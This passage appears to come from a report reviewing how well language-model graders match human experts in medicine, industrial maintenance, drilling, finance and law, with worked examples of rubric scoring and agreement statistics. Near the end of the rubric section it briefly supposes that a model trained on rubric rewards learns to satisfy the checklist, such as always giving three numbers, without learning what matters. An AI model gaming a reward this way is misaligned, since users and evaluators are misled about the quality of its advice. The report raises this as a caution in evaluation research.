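Suppose four experts all give a text 4 out of 5 and the grader gives it 5. The distributions don't overlap, so the divergence is 1. If the experts instead give 3, 4, 4 and 5, and the grader again gives 5, the grader is still one point above the median, but the divergence is only 0.55 because one expert also gave 5. The measure is therefore stricter on texts that the experts rate unanimously, as Pakull and colleagues acknowledge.

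Mean absolute error does not have this problem. It fell modestly as the experts' agreement rose, so the graders' scores were closer to the experts' median on the clearer cases. For pairs of discharge summaries, accuracy rose sharply between low and medium agreement and then levelled off. The graders therefore did not do worst on the clear cases in any way that would matter to a hospital. Errors on unanimous texts are still the hardest to excuse, because a debatable reference cannot explain them.

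### Written rules and examples

Written rules made scoring worse for every model in this audit, although such rules are used to train human raters. The mean absolute error rose by 0.015 to 0.25 points, with the largest increase for Qwen3-235B Thinking. Examples reduced the error by 0.055 to 0.08 points for three models, including gpt-oss-120b, but slightly increased it for Qwen3-235B Instruct.

Pakull and colleagues suggest that a model already has a usable sense of words like "thorough" from its training. In their view, a written rule replaces that sense with a definition the model must apply while grading, whereas an example refines it. This is a conjecture. Another possible explanation is that the experts followed their codebook loosely, so a grader that followed it strictly would match their scores less closely.

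The pattern did not hold on the other tasks. For Qwen3-235B Instruct, examples raised accuracy on the discharge summaries by 10 points but lowered the recall of errors by 15. Rules lowered accuracy by 7 points and raised recall by 10. The higher recall may not mean the grader was more competent, because this grader raised many false alarms. No prompt improved all three tasks for any of the models.

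Studies in English also disagree about examples and rules. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of model graders in healthcare, describes a study of clinical summaries in which examples made GPT-4o a worse grader. In another study it describes, GPT-4o scored answers to medical questions from 0 to 3, and its average error fell from 1.20 to 0.94 with examples and to 0.62 with detailed guidelines. The developers had refined the prompt with the guidelines over several rounds, and the set contained only 94 items, so part of the gain may not carry over to new questions. The result still shows that rules don't always hurt. A hospital has to test a prompt with its own grader on the intended task.

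### How other health graders have been tested

Few health studies have checked for both faults. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 studies published up to January 2026. Of these, 36 did not test for any bias, and only three tested the effect of order. Thirteen studies used no human experts, and the others used a median of three.

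The same review uses the term "shared ignorance" for graders accepting mistakes they would have made themselves, which also happened in the finance study. Only someone who knows the right answer can reveal such mistakes, so the 13 studies without experts are hard to interpret.

A larger review, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers 134 studies and finds mostly moderate to strong agreement between model graders and experts where researchers checked it. Raw agreement ranged from 66% to 96% in 13 studies, and Cohen's kappa from 0.59 to 0.88 in ten. The standard used to count agreement can account for much of such variation. In one study, a grader agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time.

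That review also describes failures that look like missing knowledge. One concerns diagnosis coding, in which hospital staff translate a patient's record into standard codes for billing and statistics. The American code set used in Taiwan has about 71,900 diagnosis codes, and coders have to combine information from several parts of the record. According to Li and colleagues, graders confused chronic conditions with newly inferred ones, mishandled conditions from the patient's past and misread terms in the prompt. These mistakes made the candidates look better than they were.

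The review attributes these findings to *Model selection meets clinical semantics* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025), which used a grader to choose which open model to train for clinical coding. The grader compared two models' definitions of the same code. A model may define a diabetes code correctly but be unable to tell whether a particular record supports it.

A newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, reached a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when checking medical concepts, but its kappa fell to 0.24 when the researchers altered the concepts. Part of the fall may come from a different mix of right and wrong items, but the result suggests that a grader that agrees closely with humans on ordinary material may still miss a change that matters.

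### Why English-language results look better

Some graders of English clinical text match clinicians. The best-known result comes from a study of patient-record summaries. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* sets out the study design, which compares graders with human experts on a validated nine-part scoring instrument. Genovese and colleagues report that the best grader, OpenAI's o3-mini, reached an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement between scores) of 0.818 with clinicians. The median difference between their scores was zero, and the grader took 22 seconds per summary, while a physician took about ten minutes. The German audit adapted the same instrument for its report and nursing summaries.

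Other studies report similar results. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a grader of answers to patients' questions about surgery agreed with the physicians' reference 93.1% of the time (kappa 0.852). *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* concludes that a panel of graders can replicate expert fact-checking of clinical summaries. On MedHELM, a large set of medical tasks, a panel's agreement with clinicians was 0.47, slightly above the 0.43 between clinicians. This is a modest result because the clinicians agreed so little with each other.

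The contrast comes partly from what researchers chose to measure. Pakull and colleagues also found agreement coefficients close to human levels for much of the scoring, and saw the problems only when they examined the size and direction of the errors. Similar problems could exist in some English studies that report only a coefficient, though o3-mini's median difference of zero is evidence against a large constant shift in that case.

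The tasks also differ. VeriFact, another English-language system, checks each statement in a summary against facts retrieved from the patient's record. In its best set-up, it agreed with clinicians on about 93% of statements. Like the grader given expert references in the finance study, it had the information it needed and mainly had to compare texts. To decide which of two discharge summaries would be more useful to the next doctor, a grader must judge what that doctor needs, which isn't in the patient's record.

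The graders also differed. The German audit left out closed frontier models and used quantised versions of its larger models, which store numbers less precisely to save memory and can be less accurate. All six models date from 2025, and a current model might do much better. In the earlier German study of clinical flashcards, Gemini 3 Flash came close to a typical physician, which shows that a grader with a reference answer can grade German text well.

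Language may still have contributed. The review of 134 studies cites work in which graders did worse in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, than in English. Pakull and colleagues tested only German documents from one hospital and used different texts for scoring, choosing and error detection. Their results cannot show how much of the difficulty came from the language, the hospital's way of writing, or the form of the task.

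## Industrial maintenance and drilling reports: few public data and few experts

Factories and drilling rigs keep most of their records private, which makes it hard for a model to learn the right answers. Researchers also have trouble finding people who can check those answers, because an engineer who knows one type of machine may know little about another. In one study, a model grader agreed with maintenance specialists less than the specialists agreed with each other. In another, small graders missed wrong numbers in drilling reports even when the prompt included the correct line. A third study gives reason to doubt the human labels, because frontier models correctly answered questions that a whole panel of practitioners got wrong.

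### Rating test tasks about equipment failure

*PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 99 tasks on predicting when equipment will fail and deciding how to respond. A task might be to estimate how many operating cycles a jet engine has left, based on its sensor readings. A small group of asset specialists, a data scientist and a maintenance technician wrote the tasks without help from a language model.

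Two specialists then rated each of 30 sampled tasks from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent) on three criteria. The first was realism, meaning that the task sounds like a request a plant manager or technician would make. The second was well-calibrated difficulty, meaning that an expert could solve the task with the data and tools provided, but not trivially. The third was whether the stored answer can be verified against its source. Claude Sonnet 4.0, a model from 2025, rated the same tasks on the same scales. It was judging the quality of exam questions, so the result is only indirect evidence of how well it would judge advice on repairing a machine.

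The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between the raters, and D_e is the average disagreement expected if the same ratings were paired at random. Like Cohen's kappa, alpha is 1 for full agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. On a rating scale, alpha gives large disagreements more weight than small ones.

| Criterion | Between specialists | Grader and specialists' consensus | Grader's ratings were |
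|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | 0.78 | 0.55 | Too high |
| Calibration of difficulty | 0.74 | 0.58 | Too low |
| Correctness of the stored answer | 0.82 | 0.71 | – |
| Overall | 0.78 | 0.61 | – |

An alpha of 0.61 means that the grader's disagreement with the specialists was 39% of what chance would produce. Between specialists, it was 22%.

The comparison probably makes the grader look better than it is, because a consensus is easier to agree with than one person, as the German flashcard study showed. But the specialists all belonged to the group that wrote the tasks, and outsiders might have agreed with each other less.

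A task gets a low difficulty rating if it is too easy or too vague to solve, so the low ratings do not necessarily mean that the grader judged the work to be easy. The grader may have rated the tasks as realistic because they are full of plant vocabulary, such as HPC for high-pressure compressor. A technician also knows whether anyone would make such a request. The grader did best on the correctness of stored answers, where it had a cited source to check against.

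Alpha falls when a grader is uniformly generous or harsh, so correcting for this bias might remove part of the shortfall. Li and colleagues still kept the specialists' consensus as their standard. They consider model graders unreliable for assessing difficulty in fields that require deep expertise. The specialists differed by two or more points on 7 of the 30 tasks, and after discussion they revised six of these and replaced the seventh.

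### A drilling report with the wrong hole in it

Drilling crews keep a daily report of what they did, in terse lines full of abbreviations and measurements. *LiveDrill*, by Sengupta, El Khair and colleagues, describes a system that writes such lines from a rig's sensor data. Much of the same team then tested whether language models could grade the lines, and presented the work at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025 as *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text* (Benzine, Sengupta and colleagues).

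One reference line begins "rih halliburton 12-1/4" rss (icruise) bha" and gives depths of 6,213 to 6,401 feet. "Rih" means "run in hole", or lowering equipment into the well, and "bha" is the bottom-hole assembly, the set of tools at the lower end of the drill pipe. The system wrote "rih 12 1/2" hole with 12.5" motor head" and put the depths at 6,250 to 6,350 feet. To someone outside the trade, both lines look like the same kind of note.

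| | Reference | System's output |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 12¼ inches | 12½ inches |
| Tool | Rotary steerable system | Motor |
| Depths | 6,213 to 6,401 feet | 6,250 to 6,350 feet |
| What happened next | The crew pumped fluid while lowering the last length of pipe | The crew drilled new hole |

The last row is probably the most serious error, because the output includes drilling that is not in the reference. Naming the wrong tool also matters, because a rotary steerable system and a motor steer the bit differently. Anyone planning the next step from this line would be wrong about both the equipment in the well and the state of the hole.

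The graders received the reference line along with the output, so they could grade without knowing what had happened on the rig, but they had to know which differences matter. For example, "12-1/4" and "12.25" are the same size, but "12.5" is not. Leaving out the manufacturer's name, which sensor data may not reveal, is a much smaller fault than naming the wrong tool.

Benzine and colleagues compared three ways of grading:

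- A simple prompt asked for a single score.
- A detailed prompt listed eight weighted criteria, and the grader combined them into a score from 0 to 10 itself.
- In the third version, a separate program combined the criteria.

Only graders with at least 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) reliably tracked the technical constraints. These larger graders also benefited most from detailed instructions based on the experts' own practice. Smaller graders failed to enforce exact numbers and terms, and the detailed prompt could make their grading worse by building each mistake into a criterion's score. According to *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text*, reliability still varied widely with the prompt and the method of combining scores.

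Having a program calculate the total, instead of the model, removes one source of error. In the detailed prompt, matching the main operation is worth 50% of the score. Suppose a grader gives the line above full marks for "run in hole" and nothing for the other seven criteria. A program will always return the correct total of 5 out of 10, whereas a model that has to weigh eight criteria and give a total in one step might return 7. But if the grader wrongly accepts the hole size and the depths, the program's total will be too high.

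The example also shows a problem with the weights, because a line with the right operation but the wrong tool, size and depths can still score 5 out of 10. Someone who knows drilling has to decide whether that score is acceptable.

*From Time-Series to Text* compared three ways of generating these reports, and the system that looked up numbers with database queries produced the most accurate ones. A grader could presumably use the same queries to check the numbers.

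### When models answer questions that the human panel cannot

*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite difficulty: models could answer questions that the human respondents could not. The benchmark covers alarms from building equipment and other industrial machines. An alarm goes off when, say, the air temperature has been above 80°F for two hours, and a technician has to decide whether to look for a blocked valve, a slipping belt or something else. Each question describes the equipment and the alarm, and usually offers four possible actions.

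The correct answers come from 118 rules that reliability engineers and others developed over several years, using guidelines from ASHRAE, the professional body for heating and air-conditioning engineers. The benchmark turns these rules into 6,690 questions about 16 types of equipment.

Nine practitioners answered a sample of 40 questions and averaged 45%. The most accurate model averaged about 74% across equipment types on the full benchmark. The human sample was small, so this comparison is only rough. De Silva and colleagues conclude that the questions need specialist knowledge beyond operational experience, so the practitioners' low score doesn't show that models know more than specialists in these machines.

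On 12 of the 40 questions, no practitioner found the correct answer, though frontier models answered 10 of those 12 correctly. Twelve is surprisingly high, because if nine people guessed among four options, they would all miss about 7.5% of the questions (0.75⁹), or three in 40. Assuming all nine answered every question, they did worse than guessing on some of them, so many must have preferred the same wrong answer.

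They may have shared a misconception, and models may avoid it because the guidelines are public. But the answer key may also reflect the habits of the people who wrote the rules. A technician who knows that the valves at her site stick might sensibly inspect a valve first, even if the rule lists a different action. Her answer counts as wrong under the key, and only someone who knows both the rule and the site could judge whether it is.

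If a test of graders had used the panel's majority as the expert label, a grader that agreed with the rule writers on those ten questions would have lost 25 percentage points of agreement, even though its answers were right by the rule writers' standard.

There is not enough evidence to justify replacing the panel with the models. In another test, the researchers reversed the comparisons in the alarm conditions, so that "above 80°F" became "below 80°F", and added the option "None of the above". The original action no longer followed from the alarm, yet Claude Opus 4.6, the most accurate model on the benchmark, still chose it 63% of the time. None of the eight models tested picked "None of the above" in more than 24% of cases. The models seem to have learned which repair usually goes with which kind of alarm. A grader with the same habit would approve the usual repair even when the readings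 did not support it, although this test measured answering rather than grading.

### Who counts as an expert?

Even acknowledged experts may not give a usable standard. De Silva and colleagues asked five experts to rate a model's explanations of its answers to 27 questions. The experts reached a consensus that counted as favourable in 85% of the paired ratings, but their weighted kappa was only 0.22 to 0.28. Kappa can be low despite frequent agreement because it corrects for chance, and raters who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance. The experts agreed that most of the explanations were good, but they hardly agreed on which ones were worse.

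They agreed least about plate-and-frame heat exchangers, which require detailed operational knowledge. On multiple-choice questions about the same equipment, Claude Opus 4.6 scored over 85%. A researcher may struggle to find even two people who have maintained the same model of heat exchanger, whereas a hospital can usually find several cardiologists to settle a question in their field.

The benchmarks deal with this in different ways. In the failure-prediction study, pairs of specialists rotated across the tasks, and Li and colleagues suspect that the specialists disagreed over realism partly because aerospace and rotating-machinery engineers have different frames of reference. For *IndustrialKnowEval*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) assigned one company specialist to each of seven industrial sectors to help build the benchmark. Each sector therefore had a suitable specialist, but no second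 one from the company who might disagree with her.

A majority vote can make expert labels worse. If only one member of a panel of five has worked on cooling towers, the other four can outvote her. Researchers collecting expert labels in this field should probably record what equipment each rater has worked on and let raters abstain on the rest. They could then report a grader's agreement separately for each type of equipment. The equipment's configuration also matters. In the alarm study, removing its description from the questions lowered the accuracy of three models by 9% to 10%.

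### Where models' industrial knowledge is weak

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues is the broadest test of what models know about industry. A model wrote its 43,282 questions from public standards, papers and textbooks, and people then reviewed them. All 18 models tested scored highest on electric power and lowest on metallurgy, with averages of 76% and 60%. The strongest model, GPT-6-sol, scored 88% on electric power and 78% on metallurgy.

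The mix of questions accounted for about 40% of metallurgy's shortfall in accuracy relative to the other sectors. Many metallurgy questions asked for a specific value reported in a source, which models find especially hard. When every question was single-choice, models got only 54% of these values right, a lower score than on any type of comprehension or reasoning question. Models also did poorly on formulas and on questions with several correct options, where they scored 51% because they had to select exactly the right set. A grader without a reference would therefore be weak on exact numbers and complete lists of causes, which industrial advice often depends on.

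These scores may overstate how well models would answer questions about a real plant, because every question comes from a public document. But few engineers would remember a value from a particular paper, so a low score on questions that ask for one does not always indicate a gap in practical knowledge.

The same study shows how much a grader can affect the results when answers are open-ended. Qwen-Plus and GPT-6-sol graded the same answers with the same reference answers and scoring rules:

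| Type of open-ended question | Average score from Qwen-Plus | Average score from GPT-6-sol |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 0.482 | 0.520 |
| Comprehension | 0.561 | 0.572 |
| Reasoning | 0.522 | 0.525 |
| Engineering application | 0.715 | 0.553 |

Qwen-Plus graded memory questions slightly more harshly but engineering problems, such as fault diagnosis, far more generously, so subtracting a constant from its scores would not fix them. When Qwen-Plus was the grader, models looked much better at applying engineering knowledge than at recalling it. Most of that advantage disappeared when GPT-6-sol was the grader.

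A third grader, Qwen3.7-Plus, gave almost the same average as GPT-6-sol across all the benchmark's engineering answers. Their agreement suggests that the other grader, Qwen-Plus, was too lenient, although two strict graders could share a mistake. All three graders ranked the models in nearly the same order, so the choice of grader matters less for picking the best model than for deciding whether any model is good enough.

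### Checking advice against the machine

None of these studies tested a grader on advice that a plant was about to act on, and no such test seems to have been published. The drilling graders compared finished lines with references, the alarm questions were multiple choice, and Li and colleagues say their benchmark is no substitute for live deployment. However, some advice about machines can be checked against measurements instead of an expert's opinion, unlike advice in law and much of medicine.

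The most direct way to check a prediction is to compare it with what happened later. If a model predicts that an engine has 40 cycles left and the engine fails after 55, the error is 15 cycles, and nobody has to judge how convincing the explanation was. Li and colleagues score predictions this way on public datasets that record when equipment failed. For one group of engines, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 was off by 14.8 cycles on average, compared with 10.5 for a published baseline.

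In a working plant, following a model's maintenance advice can make it hard to tell whether the advice was right. If a model recommends replacing a bearing this week and the crew does so, no failure follows, whether the old bearing had two days left or two years. An engineer would have to inspect the removed part to learn whether it needed replacing. Datasets in which equipment runs until it fails avoid this problem, but they come from simulations and test rigs, where letting a machine break is acceptable. Serious failures are also rare, so a plant might wait years for enough of them to evaluate a model.

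Physical limits and recorded measurements give faster answers. A program could compare the depths in a drilling report with the rig's own depth readings, compare the hole size with the list of tools in the well, and check that the report's numbers are consistent. In another example from Sengupta and colleagues, the system reported drilling from 8,300 to 9,200 feet and then gave a figure of 1,000 feet. If that was meant as the distance drilled, it is wrong, because the difference is 900 feet. But a limit can reject only what is impossible. Drilling from 8,300 to 9,200 feet is possible, so only the rig's records show that the crew drilled from 8,815 to 9,303.

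Software can enforce logical constraints in the same way. In *DTScribe*, Fiter, Portocarrero and Oakes (2026) used language models to turn papers about digital twins (software replicas of physical systems) into formal descriptions. They recommend at least two rounds of correction by a program that checks the description's logic, but advise against using model graders when extracting the system's characteristics. The program can reject a description that breaks the formal rules, but it cannot check whether a sensor in the description exists.

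Simulation is the closest substitute for an answer key when advice concerns an action. An engineer could simulate an air-handling unit with a stuck valve and give the readings to the candidate. She would know the right diagnosis because she caused the fault, and she could apply the proposed repair to see whether the temperature returns to normal. Wang and colleagues mention a benchmark, ENGDESIGN, that uses simulation to validate engineering designs. However, a simulator can reproduce only the faults its developers thought to include.

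The grading may also be circular. Li and colleagues warn that some of their benchmark's reference answers come from the same algorithms that the candidates can use as tools. A candidate that runs the same algorithm will then match the reference answer, even if the algorithm is wrong about the machine.

Twenty of the 99 tasks concern safety rules or whether maintenance is worth its cost, and no measurement exists to check their answers against. For these, one specialist worked out the answer from standards and published literature, a second derived it independently, and the benchmark includes only the answers on which both agreed.

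## Rubrics written by experts: what the grader no longer has to know

When no measurement can settle whether advice is right, an expert can decide in advance what a right answer must contain. The question "Is this advice on the appeal correct?" becomes a list of checks, such as "Does it state that the deadline is 10 days?" A grader can answer that from the advice alone, without knowledge of the procurement statute. The expert supplied the legal knowledge when she wrote the rubric, and she can reuse the rubric for every model that answers the same question.

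An expert who writes a weighted rubric also decides how much each point matters. GPT-4o had to weigh the points itself on the Polish exam, and it treated the central error as minor. On the German public-law exam, GPT-5 matched the human assistants only when it had the instructor's points scheme as well as the sample solution.

The criteria have to contain the missing knowledge, however. General definitions of qualities such as thoroughness made scoring worse in the German hospital audit.

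### One finance question and its 17 criteria

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, has 600 finance tasks and 500 legal ones. The 182 professionals who wrote them also wrote 19,356 criteria, 10 to 30 for each task, with whole-number weights from −10 to +10. Each criterion is supposed to test one thing, have a yes-or-no answer and include everything the grader needs to know.

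One task concerns a bank's liquidity coverage ratio, which is its easily sold assets divided by the net cash it would have to pay out over 30 days of stress. The regulatory minimum is 100%. Government bonds have lost value, lenders are demanding more collateral, and the user asks what early-warning triggers to set and what steps to take before the ratio fails. Suppose an answer does the following:

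| Criterion, shortened | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the formula for the ratio | 10 | Yes | 10 |
| Defines the point of failure | 10 | Yes | 10 |
| Gives at least three numerical early-warning triggers | 10 | Yes | 10 |
| Names all four steps: payment timing, same-day secured borrowing, better collateral, asset sales | 10 | No | 0 |
| Chooses triggers by working back from the failure | 9 | Yes | 9 |
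| Names at least three live metrics to watch | 8 | Yes | 8 |
| Explains how to swap into better collateral | 7 | Yes | 7 |
| Uses same-day secured borrowing before longer loans | 7 | No | 0 |
| Adds a charge to new trades that worsen liquidity | 3 | No | 0 |
| Eight other criteria | 50 | Three of them | 21 |
| Total | 124 | | 75 |

The grader checks each criterion separately, and the score is

score = sum of the weights of all criteria met / sum of the positive weights

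which here is 75/124, or 0.60. The best of the 20 models in the study averaged 0.51 on the finance tasks.

In the criterion about borrowing, the expert states the correct order, so the grader only has to compare it with the answer. If the expert had written only "the correct order", the grader would need to know what that order was. In a legal task about a man charged with wiretapping for filming a police officer, an answer earns 10 points for citing *Glik v. Cunniffe* and loses points for mentioning *State v. Gerring*. The grader can deduct those points without knowing why *Gerring* counts against an answer.

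The experts' rubrics also have flaws. The criterion with four steps tests four things together and overlaps with other criteria, so an answer that left out secured borrowing would lose 24 of the 124 points. The criterion also requires asset sales, although the user had asked how to avoid forced ones. Planned sales are consistent with that request, but a plan that protected the ratio without selling anything would lose all ten points.

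Other experts reviewed the criteria and agreed with 93.9% of them, which leaves about one disputed criterion in a rubric of this length. They judged whether the criteria were sound, which is easier than judging whether any were missing.

### Agreement on single criteria

To choose a grader, Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and three models check, criterion by criterion, the answers GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written for 101 tasks.

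| Rater | Average kappa with an expert |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 |
| The other expert | 0.589 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 |

GPT-4.1 and o4-mini agreed with an expert about as well as another expert did. Every figure measures agreement with one expert at a time, not with a majority, so the comparison is fair. Claude Haiku 4.5 did somewhat worse, so the choice of grader still matters even when the rubric supplies the knowledge. The study has no results for the same graders without the rubrics, so it cannot show how much the rubrics helped.

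A kappa of 0.60 is also rather low for criteria that are meant to be objective. If answers meet half of the criteria, this kappa corresponds to 80% agreement, so two raters would disagree on three or four of the 17 criteria in the liquidity task. Some of those disagreements would cancel out in the total, but one disagreement on a ten-point criterion changes the score by 0.08.

HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, applies the same method to medicine. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation, and GPT-4.1 is the grader.

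OpenAI's team tested GPT-4.1 as a grader against physicians' verdicts, which *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) later reanalysed. GPT-4.1's macro F1 was 0.709. Macro F1 averages separate accuracy scores for the criteria an answer meets and those it fails, so a grader that marked every criterion as met would score only about 0.44, even though physicians judged criteria met 77% of the time. Macro F1 between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme, so GPT-4.1 agreed with them roughly as well as they agreed with each other.

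That validation covered only 34 criteria, such as asking for missing context or referring emergencies, which recur across many conversations. Most describe what a good answer should do, according to the three models that Borgohain and Mariathas used to classify the wording. A criterion that names a specific dose is probably easier to check. GPT-4.1 may therefore do better on the thousands of criteria written for single conversations, but the validation did not test it on them.

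The physicians disagreed with each other on 22.5% of cases, which limits how well any grader could score. They disagreed on 28% of cases when the question was ambiguous or left out information, compared with 13% both when nothing was uncertain and when the medicine itself was uncertain. Fuller questions should therefore remove some of the disagreement, though Borgohain and Mariathas found that ambiguity and missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

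OpenAI has since released HealthBench Professional, a benchmark with questions from clinicians. *MDIA* (2026), a paper about a system built for the benchmark, reports that OpenAI selected the benchmark's 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations. Physicians' own answers scored 43.7 out of 100, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and the same model in OpenAI's product for clinicians scored 59.0. The physicians had unlimited time and internet access, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, from Becker's Physician Leadership. The article also notes that OpenAI built the benchmark and tested its own models on it.

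The models may have given better advice than the physicians. But a rubric with many positive criteria also rewards completeness, and a physician may leave out points that a colleague would take for granted. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length. This may be because a long answer has more chances to meet a criterion.

### Wrong answers that pass

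Agreement between two raters on every criterion doesn't establish that the answer is safe. In the liquidity task, the rubric requires at least three numerical triggers but doesn't fix the numbers. An answer could tell the bank to act when its ratio falls to 95%, which is already below the regulatory minimum. A grader that applied the criterion literally would give it all ten points. To withhold them, the grader would have to know the minimum, which the rubric was supposed to make unnecessary.

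All 17 weights in this rubric are positive, so no other criterion would correct the score. Even where a rubric has negative criteria, good points can outweigh a serious error. *PRBench* reserves weights of −8 to −10 for errors that make a response invalid, harmful or unethical. If the liquidity rubric had one such criterion at −10, an answer that made the error but met all 17 positive criteria would still score 114/124, or 0.92. The Polish exam avoids this problem by failing any judgment that contains a fundamental error, whatever its total score. *InclusionMed* describes medical tasks in which a model succeeds only if it passes both a rubric and separate software checks.

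The expert also has to foresee the error. The wiretapping rubric deducts points for one named case, but, like the Polish answer key, it cannot list everything a model might invent. A criterion that covers more errors usually requires the grader to know more. For example, an expert could add "cites no law that does not exist", which would cover errors she had not thought of, but the grader would need to know the law or look it up.

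An ophthalmology study suggests that criteria that call for judgment have a similar problem. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues (2026) had a panel of models grade answers to patients' questions, with a specialist's reference answer in the prompt. The specialist and a trainee rated 640 of the same answers.

| Criterion | Panel and specialist (kappa) | Trainee and specialist (kappa) |
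|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.788 | 0.664 |
| Empathy | 0.791 | 0.650 |
| Completeness | 0.436 | 0.572 |

The panel agreed with the specialist more than the trainee did on accuracy, probably because the specialist had written the reference answers. On completeness, the panel agreed with him less than the trainee did, even though the criterion was only whether the answer addressed every medical question in the message. Graders evidently needed some judgment to decide what counted as a medical question and what counted as addressing it. The empathy result shows that a criterion that sounds subjective can still be easy to apply when its levels are well defined.

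A high score may mean less once people or models work towards it. Nagl warns that law students who get feedback from a rubric may learn the rubric instead of the law, and nobody has yet shown whether their skill improves or only their scores. The same could happen to models, since some developers now use rubric scores as rewards in training. A model trained on the liquidity rubric could learn to include three numbers in every answer without learning which ones matter for protecting a bank.

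### Rubrics written by models

Expert rubrics take a lot of work. In *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, OpenAI reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 model responses, and that their feedback becomes rubrics and other criteria. Few organisations could afford that, so some may have a model write the criteria instead, but a model that lacks the deadline for an appeal can't write a criterion that states it. If it makes up a date, the rubric may do the same harm as the wrong reference answers in the finance study.

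In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared human-written and model-written rubrics on 1,147 pairs of answers to general questions. They chose pairs that were hard to judge, for example because the worse answer was longer or better formatted. Most graders without rubrics picked the better answer 40% to 47% of the time. Graders that first wrote their own rubrics reached about 58%, and human rubrics raised accuracy by another 27 points. Giving the models more computation to write rubrics did not close the gap.

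The rubrics seem to have been the main problem. Human graders' accuracy fell from 92% with human rubrics to 61% with generated ones, and Gemini's fell from 83% to 54%. In one example, a generated rubric let unsafe content pass. These were everyday questions, so the difficulty was mostly working out what the user needed. On specialist questions, the model would also need to know the facts.

For finance, *FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tries to supply the facts through research. Experts write general guidance once, on matters such as what evidence is acceptable and how to allocate points. For each question, GPT-5.6 Sol then looks up or calculates every expected value, using only sources available by a stated date. Claude Opus 5 reopens the sources and repeats the calculations, and a program checks that the rubric follows the rules. If the rubric still fails, the system asks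 a person to step in.

The resulting scores tracked those from expert rubrics as closely as the best competing method's did. The generated rubrics contained the expert's expected value for only 41% to 81% of the expert's criteria, depending on the benchmark, though this was more than any other method achieved. When Lee and colleagues checked only whether a rubric covered the same point, regardless of the value, the competing methods covered between 47% and 95%. So models often worked out what to check without finding the value the expert considered correct. Some mismatches may be defensible alternatives, because analysts can define a financial measure in more than one way.

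The research also depends on which sources the system can access. A bank can connect its internal data, but the system cannot look up what an engineer knows about a pump and has never written down. A good rubric also will not make up for a poor grader. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that weak graders could not distinguish expert writing from a model's, even with rubrics.

It may be cheaper to have a model draft the rubric and an expert correct it. According to Nagl, no study has yet settled whether expert correction makes generated legal rubrics as good as expert-written ones at an acceptable cost. He recommends testing separately whether the rubric measures the right things, whether the grader applies it correctly, and whether the examiner's final mark improves.

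### Questions before and after surgery

The best result for a grader with a fixed scheme comes from two Mayo Clinic sites, where a virtual assistant answers patients' questions about their surgery. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, physicians classified 1,285 exchanges with 112 patients by deciding whether each question was within the assistant's scope, then whether the assistant had answered correctly or, if the question was out of scope, properly declined. The grader followed the same steps, with examples and the hospital's approved guidance in its prompt. The researchers had refined the prompt on 132 invented questions and did not change it for the real ones.

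The 93.1% agreement mentioned earlier (kappa 0.852) is the share of exchanges in which the grader chose the same one of four categories as the physicians. Treating each response simply as right or wrong gives these counts:

| | Physicians: correct | Physicians: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: correct | 878 | 35 |
| Grader: incorrect | 50 | 322 |

The true-positive rate is 95% and the true-negative rate is 90%, so J is 0.85. The grader and the assistant were both Gemini 2.5 Flash, which might make the grader overlook the assistant's mistakes. The 35 wrong responses it accepted already include any mistakes it missed for this reason, because physicians determined which responses were wrong.

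A fixed scheme may be enough to evaluate a service like this. Patients ask similar questions before and after each kind of operation, the hospital has already approved the right advice, and the assistant is supposed to decline everything else. Whether the grader understands surgery matters little, as long as its verdicts match the physicians' on the questions patients ask. A bank that checks for the same disclosures in every customer letter is in a similar position. Demanding perfect agreement would be unreasonable, since experts don't agree perfectly either.

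The hospital would still have to decide whether it can accept the remaining errors. About 4% of the responses the grader passed were wrong. The researchers examined the 50 correct responses that the grader rejected and found that it was often stricter than the physicians, for example about overly general answers. They did not examine the 35 wrong responses that it passed, so the study doesn't show how many of those could have harmed a patient.

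## No answer key: choosing graders by consistency, consensus and planted errors

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, October 2026) tries to narrow down the possible graders before an expert spends any time on them. Dental hygiene programmes in the United States struggle to find enough instructors, so the researchers trained small models to give students feedback on practice cases. They needed a grader for that feedback, but no instructor had graded any of it, and the only reference answers came from another model, Claude Sonnet 5.

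### Screening graders for a dental hygiene coach

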